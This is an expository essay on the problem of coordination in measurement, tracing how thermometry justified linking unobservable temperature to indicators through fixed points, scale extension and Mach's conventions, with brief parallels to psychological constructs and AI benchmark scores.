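# The Problem of Coordination in Measurement: Linking Unobservable Quantities to Observations

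## The circle in measuring what cannot be observed

The problem of coordination is how to justify the link between a quantity that nobody can observe directly and the procedure for measuring it. Temperature is the standard example. Someone reading a mercury thermometer sees the length of the mercury column and reports a temperature, relying on a law that connects the two. Scientists usually establish such a law by measuring both quantities, but to measure temperature they would need a thermometer that they already had reason to trust.

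Physicists and instrument makers worked on this difficulty through the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Ernst Mach, the Austrian physicist and philosopher, concluded in 1896 that the choice of a standard thermometer is a convention. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of physics, wrote about the problem in 1920 under the name "coordination". Current discussion mostly starts from *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a history of thermometry by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, and *Scientific Representation* (2008) by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

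*Pluralizing measurement* describes how the difficulty with heat also arises in geodesy. To measure how far the earth departs from a sphere, scientists had to make detailed assumptions about the earth, and they might have no evidence for those assumptions except the same measurements. A psychologist who infers anxiety from a questionnaire is in a similar position, as is an AI developer who infers reasoning ability from a test score.

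### The argument in four steps

Chang's statement of the problem has four steps, which NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, sets out roughly like this:

1. We want to know the value of a quantity X.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we observe something else, Y, and infer X from it.
3. The inference needs a function that gives a value of X for each value of Y, written X = f(Y).
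4. We cannot discover or test the form of f by experiment, because the experiment would require values of X as well as values of Y.

In a thermometer, X is temperature and Y is the length of the column. Y is the *indicator*, the observable from which we infer X, and f is the *measurement law*.

The first three steps describe ordinary practice, and the fourth is often harmless. For example, the maker of a spring scale infers weight from the stretch of a spring, but can check the inference by hanging known weights on the hook. The known weights come from a balance, where two equal weights on one pan together weigh twice as much as either one. In 1920, the physicist Norman Campbell called this kind of measurement "fundamental" because it does not depend on measuring anything else. Temperatures cannot be added in this way, since pouring two bowls of lukewarm water together does not make hot water.

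Slowly warming a bath and plotting the length of the column against temperature cannot settle f by itself, because the temperature values must come from a thermometer. If they come from the one under test, the graph will be a straight line however the mercury expands.

If the reference temperatures come from another thermometer, the calibration is only as good as that thermometer. This is not a serious problem in a modern laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of an experimenter who wants to use a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The experimenter can calibrate it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which works on a different principle. The problem arises before anyone has a trustworthy gas thermometer. *Statistics is not measurement*, a critique of psychometric scales, also places the problem in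 the early stages of an inquiry, when no independent method exists.

### Three liquids in one bath

The circle would matter less if every reasonable guess at f led to the same temperatures. It does not.

Suppose that ice always melts at one temperature and that water always boils at another. A thermometer maker puts a sealed tube of liquid into melting ice and marks the level 0, puts it into boiling water and marks the level 100, and divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. If L is the length of the column, and L₀ and L₁₀₀ are its lengths at the two marks, the number on the tube is

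t = 100 × (L − L₀) / (L₁₀₀ − L₀).

This formula already contains a choice of f. It makes temperature a linear function of length, so equal steps along the glass count as equal steps in temperature. Anyone can apply the formula to any liquid, and Chang tabulates the results for three.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

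When the mercury has climbed halfway, the alcohol has covered 44 per cent of its distance and the water about a quarter. The liquids expand in different patterns, so better glassblowing would not remove the difference. Measured in mercury degrees, water expands slowly at first and then faster and faster, but one could equally measure in water degrees, and then the mercury would start fast and slow down.

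The obvious criterion is that the right liquid expands uniformly with temperature, by equal amounts for equal rises. This criterion is sound, but checking whether a liquid meets it takes us back to step four. Touch is independent of all three instruments, but it is far too coarse. We can often feel which of two baths is hotter, but not whether the rise in temperature from the first to the second equals the rise from the second to a third. We also can't choose the reading that most of the liquids give, since no two of them agree.

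The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to using the laws of heat to pick out the right temperature scale, because nobody can apply such a law to actual objects before choosing a standard of temperature, and that choice affects whether the law comes out true. For example, suppose a kettle passes through 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 degrees on a mercury thermometer at intervals of exactly one minute. The mercury thermometer shows it warming at a steady 25 degrees a minute, but a water thermometer shows it warming 5 degrees in the first minute, then 21, 31 and 43. A physicist testing a law of steady heating would call it confirmed by the mercury readings and refuted by the water readings, even though both come from the same kettle on the same stove.

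Operationalists hold that the procedure of measurement fixes the meaning of the quantity word. A strict operationalist would therefore say that the table lists three different quantities and deny that the question has an answer. But a science with a separate temperature for every liquid would lose most of what makes its laws simple and general. Realists take temperature to be a property that things have whether or not anyone measures it. On their view at most one column of the table can be correct, and the four-step problem is hardest for them because they must explain how anyone could find out which.

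### What the thermometers agree about

Philosophers of measurement distinguish a *reading*, which is a state of the instrument, from an *outcome*, which is a claim about the object. Luchetti's *From successful measurement to the birth of a law* uses the example of a thermometer under a patient's arm. The reading is the length at which the mercury stops, and the outcome is that the patient's temperature is 37.5 °C. Inferring the outcome from the reading requires a scale, a function from length to temperature, and some allowance for error and disturbing influences.

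The number 26 in the water column can be taken as a reading, meaning that the water stands at the twenty-sixth mark, which anyone can check by looking. It can also be taken as an outcome, meaning that the bath's temperature is 26 degrees, which the mercury user denies.

The liquids also put the baths in the table in the same order, so a bath that is hotter by mercury is hotter by alcohol and by water. (In a finer table water would fail even here, because it shrinks slightly as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C.) Each liquid can therefore serve, at least over most of its range, as a *thermoscope*, a device that shows which of two things is hotter but not by how much. But the liquids give different sizes for the gaps between the baths' temperatures.

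The psychologist S. S. Stevens supplied the usual vocabulary for this in 1946. He sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information about the objects.

| Scale type | What carries information | Permitted change of numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Sameness of class | Any one-to-one relabelling | Species |
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keeps the order | Mohs hardness of minerals |
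| Interval | Order and differences | x becomes λx + μ, with λ > 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | x becomes λx, with λ > 0 | Length |

A *monotone transformation* changes the numbers on a scale but keeps their order, though it may stretch some gaps and squeeze others. Interval scales allow only a narrower kind, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. This conversion keeps equal differences equal but does not preserve ratios. A bath at 60 °C has twice the Celsius number of a bath at 30 °C, but the same baths measure 140 and 86 in Fahrenheit.

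The three thermometers differ in more than their units. Suppose an interval-scale conversion λx + μ turned mercury numbers into water numbers. Both thermometers show 0 in melting ice, so μ must be 0. Both show 100 in boiling water, so λ must be 1. The conversion would then leave every number unchanged, but when the mercury thermometer shows 50, the water thermometer shows 26. The conversion from mercury to water is therefore monotone but does not have the form λx + μ.

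This affects even simple comparisons. Suppose one heater warms a bath from 0 to 50 degrees on the mercury scale, and another warms a second bath from 75 to 100. The first heater produces twice the rise on that scale, but on the water scale the rises are 26 and 43 degrees, so the second heater produces the larger one. The mercury and water readings still correlate at about 0.96 across the five rows, so a high correlation is not enough to show that two instruments measure on the same scale.

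Anyone who reports temperatures on an interval scale is therefore claiming more than the shared behaviour of the liquids supports, and the additional content has to come from f. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Discourse on measurement* with a single thermometer. The mercury rises from 30 to 31 °F on one occasion and falls from 45 to 44 °F on another. They ask what entitles us to say that the temperature changed by the same amount both times, and to assume that the instrument tracks the same attribute in both cases.

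### What counts as measuring X, and what is X?

Chang's argument takes for granted that there is a quantity X and that we lack only its values. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The Problem of Coordination*, also asks what X is, starting from the equations of a theory. In PV = rT, T is a symbol for a mathematical function. Physicists call it "temperature", but the familiar word does not define it, and without some link to measuring procedures the equation would be pure mathematics. To say which procedures are the right ones, we would have to know what T stands for, but to say what T stands for, we would have to point to something that the procedures pick out. Van Fraassen therefore holds that the questions "What counts as a measurement of X?" and "What is X?" cannot be answered independently of each other.

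Reichenbach saw that the link cannot simply be a function from mathematical objects to physical ones. To define a function, we must first have both sets of objects, and we do not yet have the physical set. Rigid rods, for instance, are supposed to give "equal length" its physical meaning. But a rigid rod is one that keeps the same length when we carry it about, so we already need the notion of length to pick out the rods.

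Reichenbach also met this problem in practice. Padovani (2026), in *The experimental psychology behind coordination*, describes a memo that Reichenbach wrote in November 1919, while working for a German radio company, on how to measure the degree of amplification of a signal. Three definitions were in use. Reichenbach objected to two of them because they included properties of the receiver and so measured the receiver and amplifier together. The third compared input power with output power, but tests had shown that amplification fell as the volume rose, so it did not give a single value for a given amplifier either. An engineer who chose one of these definitions was deciding both how to measure amplification and what "amplification" meant.

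Chang calls this problem the "problem of nomic measurement", from the Greek word for law, and van Fraassen calls it the "problem of coordination". The Stanford Encyclopedia treats these as names for one circularity, and most authors use them interchangeably. In measurement, *coordination* is the justified link between a theoretical quantity and a procedure for measuring it.

Luchetti thinks that the shared vocabulary has obscured the difference between *measurement coordination* and *general coordination*. Measurement coordination concerns what justifies assigning values to a quantity by a particular procedure. General coordination is broader and concerns what justifies representing a regularity in the world by a mathematical law at all. It can be a problem even when circular measurement is not, because some theoretical concepts do not refer to measurable quantities.

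Luchetti's example is Georg Ohm, who in the 1820s found the law that electric current equals voltage divided by resistance. In his early experiments, Ohm hung a magnetic needle over a wire carrying current from a battery and measured the magnetic force by the twist needed to bring the needle back to zero. Whether the twist measures the force is a question of measurement coordination, for which Ohm could rely on Coulomb's earlier work on twisted threads. Ohm later changed the apparatus and the variable, which also changed the measurement coordination. The law also required an assumption about how electrical tension is distributed along a circuit. Luchetti assigns that assumption to general coordination because it helps justify the equation as a description of circuits and does not specify how to interpret the needle. Thermometry involves both kinds of coordination, but the four-step circle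 is a problem of measurement coordination.

### Quantities of the mind

Psychologists have fewer resources for dealing with the circle. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, compares reading a thermometer with giving someone a personality questionnaire. The marks on the questionnaire are readings, and the claim that the person is highly extraverted is an outcome. As with temperature, something must link the readings to the outcome. Luchetti adds that van Fraassen's two questions tend to presuppose each other when the theory of the attribute is weak, as it is in much of psychology. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* identifies neglect of the coordination problem as one reason for the field's slow progress.

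A *construct* is an attribute that a theory or a test maker posits and that nobody observes directly. English comprehension is a construct, since an examiner sees only a candidate's answers. Psychologists call the question of whether a score measures its intended construct "construct validity". A *latent variable* is the term in a statistical model that stands for the construct. In a model of the English test, it might be a number for each candidate, estimated from the pattern of right and wrong answers, such that candidates with higher numbers are more likely to answer each question correctly. The two are easy to confuse because they usually have the same name. But a statistician can estimate the latent variable carefully and still not know whether it stands for English comprehension or for something else that helps people pass such tests, like patience.

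Scale type matters here too. Pedersen and colleagues point out that people ordinarily say "Anna is more extroverted than Debbie" but not "Anna is ten times more extroverted than Debbie." The first claim requires only an ordering, while the second requires a ratio scale. Questionnaire totals of 50 and 5 do not provide one, just as marking a hundred equal divisions on a tube of water does not make the water expand evenly.

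## Fixed points and the extension of a scale beyond them

The comparison of mercury, alcohol and water relied on the assumption that ice always melts at one temperature and water always boils at another. A *fixed point* is a phenomenon that people assume always occurs at the same temperature, and so use to mark a thermometer. Before makers agreed on such points, a reading meant little outside the workshop that made the instrument. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693, in a passage that NYU reprints, that each workman kept a private standard "without any agreement or reference to one another."

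There were many candidates for fixed points. NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature* lists the greatest summer heat, the first night frost, melting butter and the cellars of the Paris Observatory, among others. Some of these look hopeless now, but it is not obvious how anyone could have ruled them out. Checking whether butter always melts at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer, which itself needs a fixed point.

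### From touch to thermoscope to fixed point

The circle is looser than it looks, because finding out whether two temperatures are the same takes less than finding out what they are.

People first judged temperature by touch. They had no earlier standard to justify it, but they trusted it in plain cases, such as telling snow from boiling water. They came to trust the thermoscope, such as an unmarked tube of liquid, because it agreed with touch in those cases, with the liquid standing higher in whatever felt clearly hotter. But the thermoscope also distinguished baths that felt alike, and it sometimes contradicted touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the thermoscope settles at one level. It is reasonable to trust the thermoscope here, even though that trust was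 originally based on touch, because the two hands give conflicting results for the same water. Chang's *Inventing Temperature* treats this as an early case of what he calls epistemic iteration, in which a later standard corrects the earlier one it was based on.

The thermoscope can then test a candidate fixed point. An experimenter scratches the glass where the liquid stands in melting butter, melts another batch a month later, and checks whether the liquid returns to the scratch. The test requires no numbers or measurement law, but it assumes that the same level always corresponds to the same temperature. That assumption would fail if the glass had slowly shrunk, or if the liquid were water near 4 °C. Repeating the test with a different liquid in a different tube makes it more reliable, because both instruments would have to err together to give the same false result. Experimenters need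 to divide the space between two candidates into degrees only after both have passed.

### The trouble with boiling water

Boiling water did badly on this test. In the 1750s George Adams, a London instrument maker, built a thermometer with two boiling points marked. According to *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007), its frame is marked "begins to boyle" at about 204 °F and "boyles vehemently" at 212 °F, a distinction that goes back to a scale Isaac Newton published in 1701.

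Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan physicist and geologist, found a similar spread and tried to explain it. He reasoned that the thin layer of water touching the heated surface, where the vapour forms, must be hotter than the rest. He wanted to measure that layer's temperature, but it was too thin to hold a thermometer, so he tried to bring a whole flask of water to the same temperature. He heated the flask slowly in an oil bath and used a neck only about a centimetre wide to limit heat loss. According to the University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling*, the water stopped boiling normally and instead produced occasional large bubbles, some violent enough to eject water from the flask, while the temperature varied between 100 °C and a little over 103 °C.

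De Luc suspected that dissolved air made ordinary water boil at a lower temperature than it otherwise would. He spent four weeks shaking a sealed flask of water to get the air out. The purged water reached 112.2 °C and then exploded into vapour. That temperature matched his earlier estimate of about 112 °C from drops of water in hot oil. He was left with an awkward choice between water containing air, which boiled steadily at a steady temperature, and pure water, which did not boil steadily.

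Later experimenters heated liquids much further past their normal boiling points, which is called *superheating*. The University of Cambridge's *The superheating race* traces the records.

| Observer | Conditions, at ordinary air pressure | Water temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| De Luc, 1772 | From hissing to a full boil | 95–100 |
| De Luc, 1772 | Narrow-necked flask in oil | 100 to just over 103 |
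| De Luc, 1772 | Water purged of air | 112.2 |
| Gay-Lussac, 1810s | Metal vessel | 100 |
| Gay-Lussac, 1810s | Glass vessel | 101.2 |
| Marcet, 1842 | Glass coated with sulphur | 99.7 |
| Marcet, 1842 | Glass treated with hot sulphuric acid | Over 105 |
| Donny, 1846 | Airless water in a special instrument | 137 |
| Dufour, 1861 | Drops floating in another liquid | 178 |
| Krebs, 1869 | Airless water, improved technique | About 200 |

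Chang repeated some of the simpler experiments. In vessels of different materials, water boiled at temperatures that varied over a range of 3 °C. According to University of Cambridge notes on the experiments, slowly heated water could keep boiling at 102–103 °C, apparently indefinitely.

All these people used thermometers with the boiling point already marked on them. A thermometer marked in one pot can still show that a second pot is hotter, because the column stands higher there. It cannot show which pot's temperature should be assigned the number 100.

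The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* explains why thermometry remained workable in the meantime. The extreme temperatures occurred before boiling, and the water cooled once steady boiling began. De Luc's water reached 112 °C without boiling, but the highest temperature he recorded during boiling was 103 °C. Ordinary habits also helped, because the air in tap or well water and the slight roughness and dirt of kitchen vessels prevent superheating. A maker who used cleaner glass and purer water would have obtained a worse fixed point.

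### The committee of 1777

In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed seven men, including De Luc and the natural philosopher Henry Cavendish, to settle the matter. Heberden, Planta and colleagues found in *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* (1777) that even the best makers placed the boiling point two or three degrees Fahrenheit apart, and traced most of the difference to two causes.

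One was air pressure. Nobody had agreed on the height of the barometer at which to mark the boiling point, and by De Luc's rule a rise from 29½ to 30½ inches of mercury raised it by 1.59 °F. The other was the temperature of the stem. Suppose a maker dips only the bulb into boiling water and leaves 180 degrees' length of mercury sticking out, 100 degrees cooler than the bulb. Mercury expands by about one part in 11,500 for each degree, so the column stands too low by

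180 × 100 / 11,500 ≈ 1.6 °F.

The committee then tested other conditions. With the bulb in the water, each extra inch of water above it raised the reading by about 0.06 °F. Heating the sides of the pot as well as the bottom also changed the reading, and the greatest variation in one thermometer on one day was half a degree. These conditions had almost no effect in the steam above the water, where the reading changed by at most a tenth of a degree whether the water boiled fast or slowly and whether the pot was deep or shallow.

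They therefore recommended hanging the thermometer in steam inside a closed pot, with nearly the whole mercury column below the lid and a loose tin plate over the chimney. The plate kept air out without letting pressure build up. They chose 29.8 inches as the standard barometer reading and printed corrections for other readings. At 29 inches, for example, the maker should put the 212 mark above the observed mercury level by 7 thousandths of the distance between the freezing and boiling points.

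The committee chose 29.8 inches partly for convenience. It was closer to the usual height of the barometer than 29.4 inches, which would have matched the average of existing thermometers, and it differed from De Luc's boiling point by a simple fraction. Another pressure would have served as well, but the committee could not choose how steady the steam would be. Readings on different days still differed, usually by no more than a quarter of a degree but once by 0.65, and the committee admitted, "We do not at all know what this difference could be owing to."

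### Keeping the point fixed

Nobody on the committee could explain why the temperature of steam should be steadier than that of the water it came from. The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* describes a dispute over this between Cavendish and De Luc. Cavendish argued that water touching a rising bubble evaporates into it, and that the evaporation cools the water to the proper boiling point before the bubble escapes. De Luc objected that steam and water mix so thoroughly that each should affect the other's temperature, and he asked what would stop the steam from cooling further once it had left the water. But he was willing to test first and look for causes later, and the readings persuaded him to accept the procedure, though not the theory. Better evidence came in 1842, when François Marcet found that water above 105 °C gave off steam only a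 few tenths of a degree above 100 °C.

Even the temperature at which steam condenses depends on its surroundings. In the 1880s the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken passed steam into air he had filtered through cotton wool, and the steam cooled without forming fog. Steam needs dust or some other surface to condense on, and without one it can stay a vapour below its supposedly fixed temperature. The committee never had this problem, perhaps because their air was dusty or because the pot always contained a water surface.

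The lower fixed point also needed care, because water can stay liquid below its freezing point. In *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783), the army physician Charles Blagden reported cooling very pure water to 21 °F before it froze and its temperature jumped to 32 °F. Thermometer makers therefore use melting ice rather than freezing water.

In each case people found out what changed the thermoscope's reading, then held it constant, corrected for it, or moved the instrument to where it had little effect. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) quotes Chang as saying that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured." Manufacturing a point in this sense is different from making it up, because no rule about vessels could have made the summer heat the same every year.

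### Frozen thermometers in Siberia

Two good fixed points do not justify readings outside them. In January 1735 Johann Georg Gmelin, a naturalist on a Russian expedition, read −120 °F on a mercury thermometer at Yeniseisk in Siberia. It was the lowest natural temperature anyone had recorded, and Gmelin believed it because a thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". But the mercury had frozen, and mercury shrinks sharply when it solidifies, so the reading was far too low. Blagden later concluded that the real temperature was probably only a few degrees below −39 °F.

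Earlier readings had already suggested that mercury thermometers were unreliable in extreme cold. In the winter of 1737, Gmelin's thermometer stood at −46 °F for two days, dropped to −108 °F at noon, and had climbed to −19 °F half an hour later. Blagden thought that the mercury had frozen and stuck in the tube, and that when the weather grew milder, the thread melted and fell into the space that the shrunken metal had left in the bulb. On this account, the reading fell because the air was getting warmer. In Lapland in 1760, Andrew Hellant held a thermometer reading −61 °F in front of a fire and the mercury fell right into the bulb, yet he still did not doubt that the thermometer showed the temperature of the air. He did notice that the weather felt less severe than his instruments indicated, and here touch, though coarse, was the better guide. Blagden thought this mismatch should have revealed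 the error, since −40 °F already splits trees and kills birds, and a temperature hundreds of degrees lower would leave nothing alive.

A colleague also told Gmelin that the mercury in a barometer had frozen. Gmelin blamed moisture left over from cleaning. His evidence was that the same mercury, once dried, stayed liquid in still greater cold. But he measured that cold with a mercury thermometer, which could be trusted only if mercury had not frozen.

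In December 1759 Joseph Adam Braun, a professor in St Petersburg, cooled a mercury thermometer with snow and acid until it read −352 °F. A few days later he broke the bulb of another and found solid metal. This proved that mercury could freeze, but not at what temperature, and Braun badly misjudged the temperature because he kept treating the mercury's contraction as it froze as a sign of further cold. Cavendish describes the solution in *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold* (1783). He had seen that melted tin and lead, like water, stay at one temperature from when they begin to solidify until they are solid throughout. He therefore put the bulb of a small mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and had the cylinder placed in a freezing mixture. While the outer mercury was freezing, it should hold the thermometer at the freezing point and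 keep the mercury inside it from freezing.

Thomas Hutchins, the governor of Albany Fort on Hudson's Bay, carried this out from 1781. In the first trial the inner thermometer sank to −40 °F and stayed there for about half an hour. A few later trials failed because the outer mercury cooled below its freezing point without solidifying, and the mercury in the thermometer froze first. Cavendish and others rechecked the surviving instruments by the 1777 rules and found that the relevant one stood at 215.3 instead of 212 at the boiling point. Correcting for this changed the reading from −40 to about −38⅔, rounded to −39. The modern value is −37.9 °F.

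Hutchins also had two thermometers filled with alcohol, which stays liquid in such cold. In one trial a mercury thermometer in the freezing mixture fell to −450 °F, while the alcohol showed that the mixture was never colder than the equivalent of −46 °F. At the committee's rate of expansion, the 404-degree difference corresponds to the mercury contracting by about 3.5 per cent.

The maker of the alcohol thermometers had matched them to mercury at two higher temperatures, but at mercury's freezing point they read only about −29 and −30. Blagden's remedy was to compare the two liquids wherever both worked and convert alcohol readings into mercury ones. By 1795, the freezing of mercury, which had ruined Gmelin's readings, had become a new fixed point, and *Observations on the best methods of producing artificial cold* treated its temperature of −39 °F as no less settled than the freezing point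 of water.

### Wedgwood's furnaces

Mercury thermometers stop working at about 600 °F, where mercury boils, but potters and metalworkers need to measure much higher temperatures. Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, first tried to judge the heat of kilns by the colour of heated samples, then by how much clay shrank (Royal Society, 2023). Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace* describes his device, the only one scientists across Europe had for such temperatures. Wedgwood fired a small clay cylinder, let it cool, and slid it along a tapering groove until it stuck. The more it had shrunk, the further it went, and marks along the groove gave the temperature in degrees of his own scale.

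These degrees had no connection with Fahrenheit's, since the clay began to shrink only at red heat. In *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), Wedgwood connected the two scales with a piece of silver, whose expansion when heated could be measured in a similar groove. The silver stood at 0 at 50 °F. In boiling water, 162 °F hotter, it had moved 8 divisions, or 20¼ °F per division. At the boiling point of mercury, 550 °F above the start, it had moved 27½ divisions, or 20 °F per division. Wedgwood said the two results agreed better than he had expected.

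He then put silver and clay together in a large oven. At one heat the clay showed 2¼ degrees and the silver 66, which he converted to 66 × 20 + 50 = 1,370 °F. At a stronger heat the clay showed 6¼ and the silver 92, or 1,890 °F. Four clay degrees thus covered 520 °F, so one was worth 130 °F, and for any clay reading W,

F = 1,077.5 + 130 W.

Wedgwood applied this rule up to the end of his scale, at W = 240.

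| Metal melting | Clay degrees | Wedgwood (°F) | Modern value (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 27 | 4,587 | 1,984 |
| Silver | 28 | 4,717 | 1,763 |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | About 2,100–2,200 |

Wedgwood's clay got the order of the melting points wrong, as well as their size. Copper has the highest melting point of the first three metals, but the clay put it lowest. Impure metal might explain some of this, but an instrument that puts temperatures in the wrong order isn't even a reliable thermoscope in that range. Anyone could have checked the order without numbers by heating the metals side by side and watching which melted first.

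Wedgwood's scale was already wrong before the long extrapolation. Silver melts at 1,763 °F, yet his silver was still solid when he pushed it along the groove at what he took to be 1,890 °F. The silver scale was therefore at least 127 degrees too high at the upper of the two points used to link the clay scale to Fahrenheit. Silver expands more per degree as it gets hotter, so a rule that worked up to 600 °F overestimated higher temperatures.

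Wedgwood looked for an independent check on his scale. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace had just shown how to measure a hot body's heat by the weight of ice it melts, and he built his own version of their apparatus. When he repeated the test with a clay piece from boiling water, he collected 22 grains of meltwater, then 12, then less than three drops, because the water kept refreezing or soaking into the ice. He gave up on the check, to his "great mortification", but continued to use the scale.

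### What an overlap can show

*Inventing Temperature* sets two conditions for extending a measurement into new territory. The new instrument must agree with the old one where both work, and its results must fit what we know about the new range by other means. Gmelin's and Hellant's readings failed the second condition, and so did Wedgwood's ordering of the melting points of metals.

Meeting the first condition proves less than it seems to. Wedgwood had only two points in common between silver and clay, and a straight line passes through any two points, so their fit was no test of the line at all. The equation

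F = 1,077.5 + 130 W + c (W − 2¼)(W − 6¼)

also fits both comparisons exactly, whatever the value of c, because the last term is zero at each of them. With c = 0 it is Wedgwood's rule, and a clay reading of 60 means about 8,880 °F. With c = −1 the same reading means about 5,770 °F. A third comparison halfway between the first two would hardly have helped, since the two rules differ there by only 4 °F, far less than anyone could detect in a furnace. Close agreement inside the overlap is compatible with a difference of thousands of degrees outside it, a problem that also arises when developers join a new AI benchmark to an old one.

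Beyond the range where the old and new instruments overlap, the old one cannot be used to check the new ones, and the best remaining evidence is agreement among several new instruments that work on different principles. *Inventing Temperature* describes how experimenters in the decades after Wedgwood estimated furnace temperatures from the expansion of platinum, the expansion of air, and the heat that hot metal gave up to water or ice. Their results varied, but they were much closer to one another than to Wedgwood's, and his scale lost credibility.

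Such agreement is weaker evidence if the methods could share an error. Platinum expands more and absorbs more heat per degree as it gets hotter. If users assume these rates are constant, a platinum expansion pyrometer and the method of cooling hot platinum in water will both give temperatures that are too high, so the two could agree quite well and still be wrong. An air thermometer is a stronger check because it relies on neither rate.

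When Blagden gave the temperature of Hutchins's mixtures as −46 °F on a standard mercury thermometer, he was reporting what mercury would have shown had it stayed liquid and kept contracting at the same rate. Mercury can be cooled a few degrees below its freezing point without solidifying, so his claim is close to something one could check. A similar claim about −100 °F could not be supported in this way. An alcohol thermometer still gives a reading at that temperature, but somebody has to decide how the mercury scale continues without mercury before the reading can be called a temperature on that scale.

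## Choosing how numbers follow the indicator: Mach's three conventions

Even two good fixed points determine only two numbers on a temperature scale. In 1817 the French physicists Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit compared how air and several solids expand when heated far beyond the steam point. Suppose we make a thermometer from each material in the usual way, with 0 at melting ice, 100 at steam, and equal degrees for equal amounts of expansion. By their measurements, when the air thermometer reads 300, the platinum one reads about 312, copper 329, glass 352 and iron 373.

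As with mercury and water, there is no better reason to say that one of these materials expands uniformly than to say it of another. In *Principles of the Theory of Heat* (1896), Mach took "uniformly" to mean only that a material expands in proportion to the chosen standard, and concluded that temperature numbers depend on three separate conventions.

### Index, substance and rule

One convention is the choice of *index*, Mach's word for the indicator. Thermometers usually show heat by a change of volume, but people have also used other properties that change as a body warms, such as its electrical resistance and the way it bends light. Another convention is the choice of substance, such as mercury, alcohol or air. The last is the rule that matches numbers to volumes, t = f(v), which Mach calls the *principle of coordination*. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal 2013)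 applies Mach's phrase to the choice of fluid. Mach lists the fluid separately, and the difference matters because one can keep the fluid and change the rule.

An index and a substance already make a useful instrument. Mach imagines a thermoscope with names instead of numbers beside its marks: freezing mercury, melting ice, melting butter, blood heat, boiling water. Its owner could recognise a state of heat and produce it again, which Mach considers the essential task. But finer work would need more and more names, and the names would not show which of two states is hotter. Numbers are names that never run out and come in a known order. Mach's *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*, an English version of the same chapter, compares a temperature to an inventory number. On this view, the state numbered 50 need not be physically halfway between the states numbered 0 and 100.

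Mach thought that experience has a bearing on conventions. When we impose a definition on Nature, he writes, "we must wait and see whether she will accord with it." For example, he defines two bodies as equally hot if neither changes the other's volume when they touch. Suppose A and C pass this test, and so do B and C. The definition does not guarantee that A and B will pass it too. People learned from experience that they do, and if they did not, the definition would lead to contradictions.

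A greater volume is not always the sign of a hotter state. Normally, when a hotter body touches a colder one, the hotter one shrinks and the colder one swells. But water is densest at about 4 °C, so if water at 3 °C touches water at 5 °C, both shrink. If water at 1 °C touches water at 3 °C, the colder water shrinks and the hotter water swells. Mach therefore advised against using water as a thermometric substance in this range.

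### Dalton's scale

The usual principle of coordination, which Mach calls the Galilean one, adds the same number of degrees each time the volume grows by the same amount. In *On Temperature* (1808), the English chemist John Dalton instead added the same number of degrees each time the volume of air grew by the same *factor*. He kept Fahrenheit's 32 and 212 for the fixed points, which are therefore eighteen ten-degree steps apart. Each step multiplied the volume by 1.0179, and 1.0179¹⁸ is about 1.376, the total expansion that he and the French chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had measured.

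It is easier to compare the two rules if both scales run from 0 at the ice point to 100 at the steam point. Take an ideal gas, meaning one that follows the simple gas law exactly, and keep its volume fixed so that its pressure is the indicator. Let p₀ be its pressure at the ice point. On the ordinary gas scale, a temperature t corresponds to the pressure

p / p₀ = 1 + t / 273.15.

At the steam point this ratio is 373.15 / 273.15 = 1.3661. Dalton's rule spreads that factor over a hundred equal multiplications, so a temperature D on his scale corresponds to

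p / p₀ = 1.3661^(D/100),

which gives

D = 100 × ln(p / p₀) / ln 1.3661.

At 50 on the ordinary scale, the pressure ratio is 323.15 / 273.15 = 1.1831. Its logarithm is 0.1681, and the logarithm of 1.3661 is 0.3120, so D = 100 × 0.1681 / 0.3120 = 53.9. At 200 the ratio is 473.15 / 273.15 = 1.7322, and D = 100 × 0.5494 / 0.3120 = 176.1. At −273.15 the pressure is zero, and the logarithm goes to minus infinity.

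| Ordinary gas scale | Pressure (ice point = 1) | Dalton's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.732 | 176.1 |
| 100 | 1.366 | 100 |
| 50 | 1.183 | 53.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −100 | 0.634 | −146.1 |
| −200 | 0.268 | −422.3 |
| −273 | 0.00055 | −2,406 |
| −273.15 | 0 | Minus infinity |

Both columns of temperatures come from the same gas, vessel and pressure gauge, and differ only in the rule for assigning numbers. The rises from 0 to 50 and from 50 to 100 on one scale are equal, but on the other they are 53.9 and 46.1 degrees. The conversion between the scales is monotone but not of the form λx + μ, so these are two different interval scales.

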